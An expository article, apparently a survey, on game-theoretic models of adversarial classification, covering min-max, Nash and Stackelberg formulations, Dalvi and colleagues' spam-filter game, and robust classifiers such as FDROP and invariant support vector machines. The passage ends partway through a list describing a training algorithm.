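# Min-max, Nash and Stackelberg games for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can change

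## Attackers, classifiers and three kinds of game

Adversarial classification means sorting inputs into classes when some of the people who supply the inputs want the sorting to go wrong. Spam filtering is the usual example. An email provider trains a filter on messages already labeled as spam or legitimate, and spammers then write new messages to get past such filters. Detecting credit-card fraud, malware and network intrusions has the same structure. Thieves, for example, adjust the amounts and locations of their charges to avoid setting off an alert.

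Ordinary training assumes that past and future data come from the same probability distribution. In these applications, future data change because of the classifier. Methods for "concept drift" let the distribution shift over time, but they treat the shift as unrelated to the classifier in use. Researchers have therefore modelled the problem as a mathematical game, in which each of two players has a set of possible actions and a loss that depends on what both do. The learner chooses the classifier, and the attacker changes inputs after training. Some papers call the attacker the adversary or the data generator.

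### A linear filter and the attack on it

For a filter, an email is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₘ). A feature is one measured property of the input, for instance 1 if the email contains the word "free" and 0 if it does not. A linear filter has a weight for each feature, and the weights together form the weight vector w. The score of an email is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

and the filter blocks the email when the score is positive.

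Suppose the weights are +1.5 for "free", +1 for "winner", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "agenda". A spam message with the words "free" and "winner" scores 2.5, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer pastes "meeting" and "agenda" at the bottom, the score falls to −0.5 and the filter lets the message through with its sales pitch unchanged.

Training needs a measure of how badly a given w does. Let the label y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, y(w·x), and it is positive when the classification is right. Counting errors would be the obvious measure, but Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, notes that minimising the count is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Support vector machines, a standard family of linear classifiers, use the hinge loss instead:

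hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin).

The spam message above has margin 2.5 and loss 0 before the change, and margin −0.5 and loss 1.5 after it. A message with margin 0.4 is on the right side but still incurs a loss of 0.6, so training pushes messages clear of the boundary. The full training objective adds a regulariser, a term that penalises large weights:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

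Here n is the number of training messages, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The regulariser is meant to stop the filter from fitting chance patterns in the training sample, but large weights also let an attacker change the score more with a single word. In the example, one "agenda" lowers the score as much as two words like "meeting".

The spammer in this example modifies inputs to a model that is already in use and leaves the provider's training data alone. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the learner ends up with a bad model. The games considered here are about evasion.

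### What each player chooses and pays

The learner's action is the weight vector w. The attacker's action is harder to write down because it concerns mail that nobody has sent yet. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, describe it by the effect it would have on the training messages, where the attacker turns each message xᵢ into an altered message x′ᵢ with the same label. The real training data don't change. The altered copies are a forecast of future mail, and the learner fits the filter to them.

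Writing x′ for all the altered messages together, the two costs are

learner: L(w, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

attacker: A(w, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ g(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + μ · T(x, x′).

The function ℓ is the learner's loss, such as the hinge loss, and g is the attacker's own loss, which for a spammer is high when spam gets a high score. The numbers cᵢ and aᵢ measure how much message i matters to each player. For example, a provider may lose customers over one blocked business letter, while a missed spam message takes up some storage. T is the transformation cost, which penalizes the attacker for changing the inputs, and μ is its weight. Without this term, a spammer could turn every advertisement into a birthday greeting without penalty. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) set T to half the squared distance between xᵢ and x′ᵢ, averaged over the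 messages.

The model makes two simplifications. It treats all senders, including honest ones, as a single attacker, on the grounds that senders do not compete with each other to get mail delivered. It also treats each round as a separate game. Brückner defends this by saying that spammers typically rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and want each campaign to pay for itself, so they would not accept losses now to learn about the filter for later.

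In a zero-sum game A = −L, so the attacker's gain is exactly the learner's loss. All other games are general-sum. Brückner and Scheffer give the example of a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details. This aim conflicts with the email provider's aim of catching spam with almost no false alarms, but the two are not exact opposites, because the fraudster gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate email.

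### Min-max, Nash and Stackelberg solutions

Each player's cost depends on both players' actions, so the best w depends on what the attacker does. Solving the game therefore requires an assumption about the attacker, and there are three main ones in the literature.

The min-max solution leaves out the attacker's costs. The learner chooses the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the w that minimises the maximum of L(w, x′) over every x′ the attacker could produce. The guarantee covers only the changes included in that maximum, such as deleting up to a fixed number of features.

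The other two solutions use the idea of a best response, a player's cheapest action given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium (w\*, x\*) each action is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone:

L(w\*, x\*) ≤ L(w, x\*) for every w, and A(w\*, x\*) ≤ A(w\*, x′) for every x′.

This suits players who move at the same time. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and gives a best response. With the learner as leader and B(w) as the set of the attacker's best responses to w, the learner's problem is

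minimise over w the maximum of L(w, x′) over x′ in B(w).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that has another player's optimisation problem as a constraint. The maximum matters only when the attacker has several equally good replies. Taking the maximum gives the pessimistic solution, in which the follower breaks ties in the way that is worst for the leader.

The min-max, Nash and Stackelberg solutions can differ even in a game with only three filters and three attacks. Each cell gives the learner's loss and then the attacker's, and each player tries to minimize its own.

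| Filter | Rewrite the spam | Send it unchanged | Sabotage the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 9, 9 |
| R2 | 5, 1 | 5, 2 | 5, 9 |
| R3 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 8, 9 |

Sabotage here means that the attacker spends heavily to make the filter fail and makes no profit. It costs the attacker 9 regardless of the filter.

The learner's worst-case costs are 9 with R1, 5 with R2 and 8 with R3, so the min-max choice is R2, which guarantees a cost of at most 5. The Nash equilibrium is R1 with rewriting. Rewriting is the attacker's best response to R1, at a cost of 1, and R1 is the learner's best response to rewriting, at a cost of 3. No other two actions in the table are best responses to each other. In the Stackelberg game, the learner leads and considers how the attacker would respond to each filter. The attacker would rewrite the spam against R1 and R2, giving the learner costs of 3 and 5.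 Against R3, the attacker would send the spam unchanged, at a cost of 1 instead of 3 for rewriting, and the learner's cost would be 2. The learner therefore picks R3.

R3 is a slightly odd choice, since R1 gives the learner a lower loss in both of the first two columns. R3 helps only by changing what the attacker does, and that works only if the attacker sees it. An attacker who expects R1 will rewrite, and a learner who chose R3 then has a loss of 4.

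The order of the three costs, 2, 3 and 5, has a general explanation. At a Nash equilibrium the learner plays the best reply to one particular attack, so its cost can never exceed the best guarantee against all attacks. A leader can always commit to the Nash filter, so it does at least as well as at the equilibrium when the attacker's best response is unique. With ties, the leader can do worse. If rewriting against R3 cost the attacker 1 instead of 3, the attacker would be indifferent between an action that costs the learner 4 and one that costs 2. A pessimistic learner would then count R3 as 4 and go back to R1.

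All of this holds only while the attacker behaves as the table predicts. If he does sabotage the filter, the learner's cost is 5 under R2, 9 under R1 and 8 under R3. The min-max learner accepts a cost 2 or 3 higher in the normal case to guard against an attacker who will hurt himself to do harm, or whose real costs differ from those in the table. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would want only to raise the learner's cost. Sabotage would then be a sensible attack and the learner would choose R2 under all three solutions, so the choice between them matters only in general-sum games.

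Which game fits depends on what each player knows when it moves. Brückner's example of simultaneous moves is filtering outgoing mail. A spammer whose first batch looks suspicious loses the account, and other providers may blacklist the server of a provider that lets the batch out, so neither gets a second try. Filters that a security company releases to customers at intervals fit the Stackelberg game, because a spammer can study each release before writing messages to get past it. Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, borrowed this order of moves from physical security, where a defender first allocates protection and an attacker then chooses a target. Real attackers usually lack full knowledge of the filter, since, as Brückner and colleagues remark, neither email providers nor card companies publish their defences in full.

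The Nash solution requires more assumptions. Both players must know both cost functions and minimise their own costs. The equilibrium must also be unique, since a learner who plays one equilibrium against an attacker who plays another can do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and Scheffer add that the same can happen if the attacker abandons the equilibrium, and the 9 in the top right corner of the table is a small example.

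### A spammer against naive Bayes

The field took shape around *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which defines a game between a spam filter and a spammer and works out one move for each. It does not use a min-max, Nash or Stackelberg solution. Vassilev and colleagues list the paper among the earliest work on evasion.

The starting filter is naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for filtering spam. It assumes that the words of an email are independent given the class, so each feature contributes a separate term. That term is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed value's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. The sum of these terms, plus a term for how common spam is overall, is the log odds that the email is spam. If each feature records whether a word is present, the log odds are again a linear function of the features.

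The filter flags an email when the log odds of spam exceed a threshold set by the penalties for errors. Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for each correct decision and −1 for each missed spam, and tried −10, −100 and −1000 for a legitimate email in the spam folder. Under their formula, the filter flags an email only if the odds of spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to 1, respectively. The spammer earned 20 points for each spam delivered and lost points for each change. With these payoffs the game is general-sum, because a false alarm lowers the filter's score without raising the spammer's. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) nevertheless list the paper among zero-sum approaches in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*.

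The spammer moves against the naive Bayes filter on the belief that the learner does not expect an attack. Call the amount by which an email's log odds exceed the threshold its gap. The spammer wants the cheapest set of feature changes whose combined effect on the log odds closes the gap. This is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every possible change, and it contains the knapsack problem, so it is NP-hard. Rounding the log odds to whole steps makes it manageable. Let C(i, g) be the lowest cost of closing a gap g using only the first i features. Then

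C(i, g) = the minimum, over the values v that feature i can take, of [cost of changing feature i to v + C(i − 1, g − drop in log odds from that change)],

where leaving the feature alone is free and lowers nothing, C is 0 once g is 0 or less, and C is infinite when a gap remains and no features are left. A computer can fill in these values one after another, in time proportional to the gap times the total number of feature values. The spammer sends the disguised version if the disguise costs less than the 20 points that delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the original.

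The learner now replies. Legitimate senders do not disguise anything, so the only quantity that changes is the probability of seeing an email x′ given that it is spam. The new value is the total probability of all the spam messages that the spammer would turn into x′:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x whose disguised form is x′.

Spam stays as written, and counts toward its own probability, either when naive Bayes already lets it through or when it looks so much like spam that no disguise is worthwhile. With a real vocabulary, x′ has too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues proved that undoing single changes in x′ gives a lower bound on the part of the sum that comes from disguised messages, and found that the bound worked well in practice.

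An email just under the old threshold and padded with innocent words therefore becomes highly suspect, because a lot of spam would end up looking like that. Less obviously, the revised filter lets through an email that naive Bayes would flag but that a spammer could easily have disguised. It gives that email a spam probability of zero, because no spammer who optimises would have sent it in that form.

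Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on two collections of email. The larger, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add words at 1 point per word, add words at 0.1 points per character, or swap words for synonyms from the WordNet dictionary at 1 point per swap. Delivery was worth 20 points, enough for up to 20 added words, 200 added characters or 20 swaps. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

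| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes, penalty 10 | Revised filter, penalty 10 | Naive Bayes, penalty 1000 | Revised filter, penalty 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Twenty well-chosen words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The revised filter did as well against added words as naive Bayes had done with no attacker, and it recovered most of the performance lost to synonyms. It also made fewer false alarms than naive Bayes, which made one or two. The revised filter made none, except for one in the synonym test at the lowest penalty.

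These numbers measure how much a learner gains from knowing exactly what the attacker will do. The spammer in the tests ran the same algorithm that the filter used to predict the spammer. A spammer who sent undisguised spam would do very well against the revised filter, for the same reason that false alarms fell. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all of the other's parameters. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption standard in game theory but unrealistic in security. Evidence from the field also suggests that it is unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked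 as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than solving an optimisation problem.

One round of responses is also not an equilibrium. The revised filter is a best response to the disguise, but the disguise is a best response to naive Bayes, which is no longer in use, so a spammer who learned of the revised filter would want a different disguise. The revised filter is not a Stackelberg solution either, because the learner chose it to counter the previous attack without considering the spammer's next reply. In the three-by-three game, the same procedure happens to end at the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary training makes no allowance for changes to the spam and gives R1, the attacker rewrites, and R1 is still the learner's best response.

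Dalvi and colleagues knew this and had reasons for stopping where they did. They stated a theorem that a Nash equilibrium exists, and that a computer can find it in reasonable time, when every change either costs one unit or is impossible. But the calculation needs the probability of every possible email. In general, there are too many possible actions for the calculation to be practical. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ different emails and 2 to the power 2ⁿ different filters, which is over four billion filters for five words. They also doubted that an opponent would play optimally, as an equilibrium strategy assumes.

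They did let the game continue over many rounds, with word-adding on Ling-Spam. In each round the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and disguised the spam to get past that model, and the learner then revised the filter. The revised filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average score kept jumping between two values because the set of innocent words kept changing. Once spammers pad their messages with a word, it becomes common in spam and no longer counts as innocent, so they drop it in the next round. It then becomes rare in spam, counts as innocent again, and returns to use the round after. The cycle shows that taking turns need not lead to an equilibrium. It does not prove that the game has none, especially as the spammer was replying to an approximation of the filter.

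## Classifiers built to survive deleted features

A min-max classifier needs only a limit on what the attacker can do, whereas the revised filter of Dalvi and colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the spammer would disguise a message. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) presents FDROP, a method for training a min-max classifier against an attacker who deletes features. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and can change up to K features of each input to zero, choosing different ones for each input.

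A spammer can delete a feature by misspelling a word, since a filter that looks for "free" does not count "fr3e". Features can also disappear without an attacker. A word like "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam in the training data and absent from later spam, and pixels in a camera can die. Globerson and Roweis trained against the worst-case deletions, which requires choosing only K, the maximum number of deleted features. Training on random deletions would have required an assumption about how likely each deletion is.

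### The worst deletion for one input

Take one training input x with label y. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the margin, and the margin is the sum of these contributions. Setting xⱼ to zero removes that contribution and leaves the others alone. The hinge loss never falls when the margin shrinks, so the attacker does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. A computer can find them by sorting, without going through every possible set of K features. If s is the sum of the K largest contributions, the worst-case hinge loss is

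max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s).

FDROP puts this in place of the hinge loss in the training objective of a support vector machine:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Suppose a spam message contains all three words that a filter uses as features, so that x = (1, 1, 1) and y = +1, and the attacker can delete one word (K = 1). The weights (1.5, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) both give a margin of 2.1 and a hinge loss of 0 before any deletion. With the first weights, the attacker deletes the first word, which leaves a margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. With the equal weights, deleting any one word leaves a margin of 1.4 and a loss of 0.

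The ordinary regulariser would also favour the equal weights here, because their squares add up to 1.47 instead of 2.43. The two methods differ more when one word predicts spam much better than the others in the training data. Ordinary training then gives that word a large weight, because the lower loss outweighs the penalty, while FDROP calculates the loss as if the word were missing. Globerson and Roweis showed this on artificial data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from a growing share of the test inputs, the error of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while FDROP's error with K = 1 stayed about the same.

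### Turning the game into one minimisation

The objective is awkward because each sᵢ is itself the answer to a maximisation problem. For a single input, write qⱼ for the contribution y·wⱼ·xⱼ, and let αⱼ be 1 if the attacker deletes feature j and 0 if not. Then

s = maximum of Σⱼ αⱼqⱼ, where every αⱼ is 0 or 1 and Σⱼ αⱼ = K.

The attacker gains nothing from deleting fractions of features. Deleting all of the feature with the larger contribution works at least as well as deleting half of it and half of another. The maximum therefore stays the same if each αⱼ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the problem becomes a linear program, which is usually easier to solve than a problem restricted to whole numbers.

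Every linear program that maximises has a dual, a matching program that minimises and has the same optimal value. In this case the dual is

s = minimum of K·z + Σⱼ uⱼ, where z + uⱼ ≥ qⱼ and uⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The variable z acts as a threshold, and uⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. Any K contributions add up to at most K·z plus their excesses, so the expression never falls below s. It equals s when z is the K-th largest contribution. With weights (1.5, 0.3, 0.3) and K = 2, we get z = 0.3 and u = (1.2, 0, 0). The total is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, the sum of the two largest contributions.

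After this step the learner no longer minimises something that the attacker maximises. Both parts are minimisations, and they merge into one:

minimise over w, ξ, z and u: (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to, for every input i and feature j,

ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + K·zᵢ + Σⱼ uᵢⱼ, ξᵢ ≥ 0, zᵢ + uᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, uᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

At the solution, ξᵢ is the worst-case hinge loss of input i. The objective is quadratic and convex and the constraints are linear, so standard software can find the best w. However, the program is large because it has one uᵢⱼ for each feature of each input. With n inputs and d features, it has on the order of n times d variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary support vector machine. For 1,000 emails and 1,000 words, that is about a million variables instead of 2,000, and Globerson and Roweis considered problems of roughly this size feasible. The method also produces only linear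 classifiers. Support vector machines can use kernel functions to draw curved boundaries, but deleting a feature changes the kernel, and Globerson and Roweis left that case open.

The learner's problem is harder when the attacker must delete the same K features from every input, as when pixels die in a camera, even though this attacker is weaker than FDROP's, who could also repeat one choice for every input. FDROP's attacker only has to make one margin at a time as small as possible, which he can do by sorting the features by their contribution to it. An attacker who makes a single choice for all inputs has to maximise a sum of hinge losses, and a deletion that lowers one input's margin may raise another's. This sum is not linear in α, because each loss stops falling once it reaches zero, so the duality step no longer works. Globerson and Roweis could solve this version only by trying every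 set of K features. With 57 features and K = 10 there are about 43 billion sets, and they often needed a K of about that size in their experiments.

### Tests on digits and email

Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used the 12 pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, on which an ordinary support vector machine had an error above 5%, and trained on only 50 images per digit. They then deleted up to 150 pixels from each of 300 test images, and repeated the experiment on 20 random samples. As more pixels were deleted, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's.

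The test deleted pixels at random, so it did not measure performance against a worst-case attacker. The attacker in FDROP's training objective is far more destructive and can, with 50 deletions, make an 8 look much like a 5, or a 9 like a 7. Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each pair of digits and each number of deletions, using 200 further images with the same deletions as the test images. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25. The support vector machine was tuned on the same images, so the comparison was fair, but this tuning requires knowing in advance how much damage to expect.

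The two spam tests also used 50 training examples and up to 50 deletions. On SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, FDROP made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when no features were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the support vector machine had overfitted the small sample, or that the mail had changed over time. The other collection was 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 words as features. FDROP made fewer errors on these emails up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters did about as well as a filter that calls every email legitimate, which has a 40% error rate on this collection.

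A later test is better evidence for real mail, because nobody deleted words from the emails. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors trained FDROP and an ordinary support vector machine on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested them on 7,500 from three others. The vocabulary had 206,908 words, which required a faster solver. FDROP with K = 14 classified 86.63% of the emails correctly, and the support vector machine 77.20%. The test shows that FDROP handles differences between people's mail better, but not how it would do against spammers who react to it.

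If deletions really are random, a learner can train for the average case instead. This is the approach of van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*. Suppose each feature vanishes with probability q, and the survivors are multiplied by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average input unchanged. The average squared loss for one input is then

(w·x − y)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

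The second term penalises large contributions to the score, and there is no inner maximisation to solve. Van der Maaten and colleagues consider worst-case methods complex, slow and designed to guard against something very unlikely in practice. This objection is fair for sensor failures and for FDROP's own digit test, but weaker for spam, where the sender chooses which words to change.

### Features of unequal value

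FDROP treats all features as equally easy to delete. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) instead gives each feature j a value vⱼ for how informative it is. The attacker can delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N, so he can remove a few informative features or many less informative ones. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) extended the theory and the experiments in a longer paper with the same title.

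Let P be the total value of all features minus N, the least value that can survive an attack. For a set J of surviving features, let V(J) be their total value. The learner solves

minimise over w, b and ξ: (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(b + Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ over j in J) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ for every input i and every J with V(J) ≥ P,

ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and |wⱼ| ≤ C for every j.

Here b is a constant added to the score, and ξᵢ is the largest amount by which input i misses the required margin. This margin is lowest after the heaviest attack and rises with the total value of the surviving features. For example, with ten features of value 1 and N = 2, the margin must be at least 1 when eight features remain and at least 1.25 when all ten remain.

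This is a linear program, but it has a constraint for every set of features that the attacker could leave behind. Dekel and Shamir allowed fractional deletions and took the dual, much as in FDROP, which reduced it to a program with on the order of n times d variables and constraints. The smaller program is exact if every value is 0 or 1. With other values the attacker faces a knapsack problem, and fractions can help him fill his budget. But he never needs to split more than one feature, and for suitably scaled inputs this changes the average loss by at most C. Dekel and colleagues wrote a special solver whose running time grows with n times d². Even so, training on MNIST required a server with 16 GB of memory.

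### The case for spreading the weight

Dekel and Shamir also replaced the regulariser, a penalty on the squared weights, with a maximum-norm bound, which limits the size of every weight to C. Under a squared penalty, the learner can give one feature a large weight and offset it with small weights elsewhere. The bound prevents this and favours dense classifiers, which draw on many features. A third option, penalising the sum of the absolute weights, tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier depends on the few features that remain. In the three-word example, the absolute weights add up to 2.1 in both cases, but the largest weight is 1.5 in one and 0.7 in the other.

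An artificial test shows the danger of relying on a few features. Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 inputs with 20 ordinary features, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and then added two copies of the label as features. With one copy missing from the test data, their linear program and a support vector machine both made no errors. With both copies missing, the support vector machine was wrong 47.7% of the time because it had put essentially all its weight on the copies. The linear program, with N = 20 and a value of 10 for each copy, had an error of 22%, close to the best possible.

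*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applies a general result on robust training to attacks on classifiers, and the maximum norm also follows from this result. Suppose the attacker's changes, added up over the features, can total at most c. He does the most damage by putting all of it into the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value, which moves the score by c times that value. Under mild conditions, training against the worst such changes is equivalent to ordinary hinge-loss training with the penalty c·max|wⱼ|. If the budget limits the straight-line distance instead, the penalty is c times the ordinary length of the weight vector w. An ordinary support vector machine is therefore a min-max classifier against an attacker who makes small changes to many features, such as by slightly blurring an image.

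Demontis and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the classifier completely and switched words on or off in spam, or added keywords to malicious PDF files. The support vector machine with the maximum-norm penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. However, it is not sparse, so a phone or other small device has to store and compute more features. A mixture of the maximum norm and the sum of absolute weights gave much sparser classifiers that were still reasonably secure.

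Evenness alone does not determine security. Demontis and colleagues measured evenness as the average absolute weight divided by the largest, which is 1 for equal weights and 0.47 for (1.5, 0.3, 0.3). On the PDF files, the classifier with the mixed penalty had less even weights than the ordinary support vector machine but was more secure. In that test the attacker could only add keywords, so the measure included changes he could not make.

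### A risk bound and an online version

Standard guarantees for machine learning fail if an attacker deletes features only after training. Dekel and Shamir proved a bound that holds anyway. Let r be the share of training inputs for which some allowed deletion leaves a margin below κV(J)/P, where κ is a positive number of the learner's choice. If b = 0, all values are positive and features lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error against the worst allowed deletions is at most

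r + √(2rβ/(n − 1)) + 2β/(n − 1), where β = ln(n/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(4PC/(κvⱼ), 1).

This bound is the simpler and looser of two forms in the longer paper. Since β has a term for each feature, the bound is useful only with many more training inputs than features. With 4,000 emails, 57 features of value 1, N = 10, C = κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.15. The bound on the error would then be about 15% even if every training email kept its required margin.

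The second algorithm avoids the large linear program. It is a version of the perceptron, a classic method that goes through the training inputs one at a time. For each input, the algorithm:

1. finds the allowed deletion that causes the largest loss;
2. leaves the weights alone if that loss is zero, and otherwise adds a small multiple of yᵢxᵢⱼ to the weight of each surviving feature;
3. cuts any weight outside the range from −C to C back to the nearest end of that range.

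The final classifier is the average of the weight vectors from every step. Its expected worst-case hinge loss exceeds that of the best classifier within the bound by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The algorithm needs the same amount of memory regardless of the number of inputs. In experiments by Dekel and colleagues, the linear program seemed more accurate when features were missing, while the online version did better when random noise replaced them.

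### How the methods compare

The 2008 paper repeated Globerson and Roweis's protocol on SpamBase and on the digits 4 and 7, with 50 training examples and random deletions. The linear program clearly outperformed FDROP's published results on both. The longer paper used larger training sets and a stronger attacker who knew the weights. For each test input, the attacker ranked the features by their contribution to the margin divided by their value, then deleted the highest-ranked ones until he reached the limit N.

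Against this attacker, FDROP and both new algorithms beat the ordinary support vector machine on all four datasets. On SpamBase and a set of 569 breast tumours with 10 features, the new algorithms did no better than FDROP, so their earlier advantage on spam disappeared. They were clearly better on MNIST and on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, averaged over all 45 pairs of digits. Dekel and colleagues attribute this pattern to neighbouring pixels carrying much the same information, which lets a classifier that spreads its weight across them use the remaining pixels when some are deleted.

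The values may also explain part of the advantage on digits. Dekel and colleagues set each vⱼ according to how well that pixel alone predicts the digit, and the same values limited the attacker in the test. Their algorithms used these values in training, while FDROP assumes that all features are equal. When they gave every MNIST pixel the same value, the attacker could ruin all the classifiers even with a small N. The good results on MNIST therefore depend on informative pixels being harder to delete. Dekel and colleagues suggest that an engineer could arrange this by using more reliable sensors for the important pixels, but the designer of a spam filter can't control which words a spammer changes.

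Deletion is also a narrow model of what spammers do, since it can only remove evidence. A guarantee against K deletions does not cover added words, which were enough to defeat naive Bayes in tests by Dalvi and colleagues. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* acknowledges this, and later work lets the attacker scale word counts up or down. FDROP may still offer some indirect protection against added words. Its training also accounts for deletions from legitimate mail, which reduces its reliance on any single innocent word such as "agenda", so a spammer would probably have to add more such words.

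In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) let the attacker set a limited number of features to any value. Their simplest defence divides the features into separate groups, trains a classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. With 900 features in nine groups, each changed feature can affect at most one vote, so four changes leave at least five votes unaffected. The learner can use unaltered test data to calculate an upper limit on the error under attack, by assuming that every affected vote goes to the wrong answer with the most votes. With 25 such classifiers recognising italic letters, the error was about 6% without an attack and at most 10% with any five features changed.

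Voting works only if each group contains enough information to classify the input, so it needs redundancy as much as the dense linear classifiers do. If an input belongs to a class only when three particular features are all present, and no other feature carries the same information, changing one of them defeats any classifier. Mesterharm and colleagues found that how much voting helped varied widely between real datasets. On a task of detecting attacks by hijacked devices, voting tolerated roughly twice as many changed features as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On a forest-cover dataset with 54 features, voting helped only when the attacker changed one or two.

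## Support vector machines trained on worst-case transformations

FDROP covers only deletions, and its quadratic program would need about ten million variables for the full MNIST training set. A year later, *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson, Roweis and a colleague, 2007) removed both limits with a support vector machine that handles any kind of change that preserves the correct label. The user supplies the set of allowed changes and a routine that finds the most damaging one for a given input and classifier.

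The changes that preserve a label depend on the input. A spammer can write "Viagra" as "V1agra" without altering the message, but one substitution and one insertion turn "Viagra" into "diagram". A 6 is still a 6 when rotated slightly, but becomes a 9 when rotated too far. Mirroring preserves an 8 but not a 2. The user can therefore specify a different set of changes for each input and label.

### A loss for the worst change

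The method works with any number of classes. The classifier gives each possible label y a score f(x, y) and predicts the label with the highest score. Let Δ(y, y′, s) be the cost of predicting y′ when the right label is y and someone has applied the change s to the input. It is usually 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The user can set it lower for drastic changes, such as overexposing a photograph until hardly anyone could label it. The worst-case cost of an input is

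C = maximum over s of Δ(y, prediction for s(x), s).

Minimising C directly is as impractical as minimising a count of errors, so Teo and colleagues minimise a larger quantity that is easier to handle:

loss = maximum over s and y′ of [f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y) + Δ(y, y′, s)].

With two labels and f(x, y) = y(w·x)/2, this is the hinge loss of the worst altered version of x. If the only allowed change is to delete up to K features, it is FDROP's loss.

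The loss has two useful properties, and each has a short proof.

- It is convex in w. For a fixed s and y′, the expression in brackets is linear in w plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex.
- It is never below C. Let s\* be the change with the highest cost and y\* the label that the classifier then predicts. Since it predicts y\*, f(s\*(x), y\*) is at least f(s\*(x), y). The bracket for this pair is therefore at least Δ(y, y\*, s\*) = C, and the loss is the largest of all the brackets.

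Neither proof depends on the shape of the set of changes, which can be finite or infinite. Earlier methods required particular shapes, such as ellipsoids around each input or polynomial curves through it. The method also works with kernel functions, as long as the routine can still find the worst change. Globerson and Roweis had left the use of kernels open for FDROP. In later work on Stackelberg games, Brückner and Scheffer obtained the invariant support vector machine as a limiting case.

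### Training on the worst versions found so far

An older way to use such knowledge is to add altered copies of the training examples, or "virtual samples". This is wasteful when the set of changes is large and impossible to do completely when it is infinite. The invariant support vector machine adds copies only as it needs them. It starts with w = 0 and an empty list for each example, and then goes through the examples repeatedly. For each example, the algorithm:

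1. calls the user's routine to find the change and wrong label with the highest loss under the current w;
2. compares this loss with the highest loss among the versions already on the example's list, or with zero if that is higher;
3. adds the new version to the list if its loss is higher by more than a tolerance ε, and then retrains w on the listed versions only.

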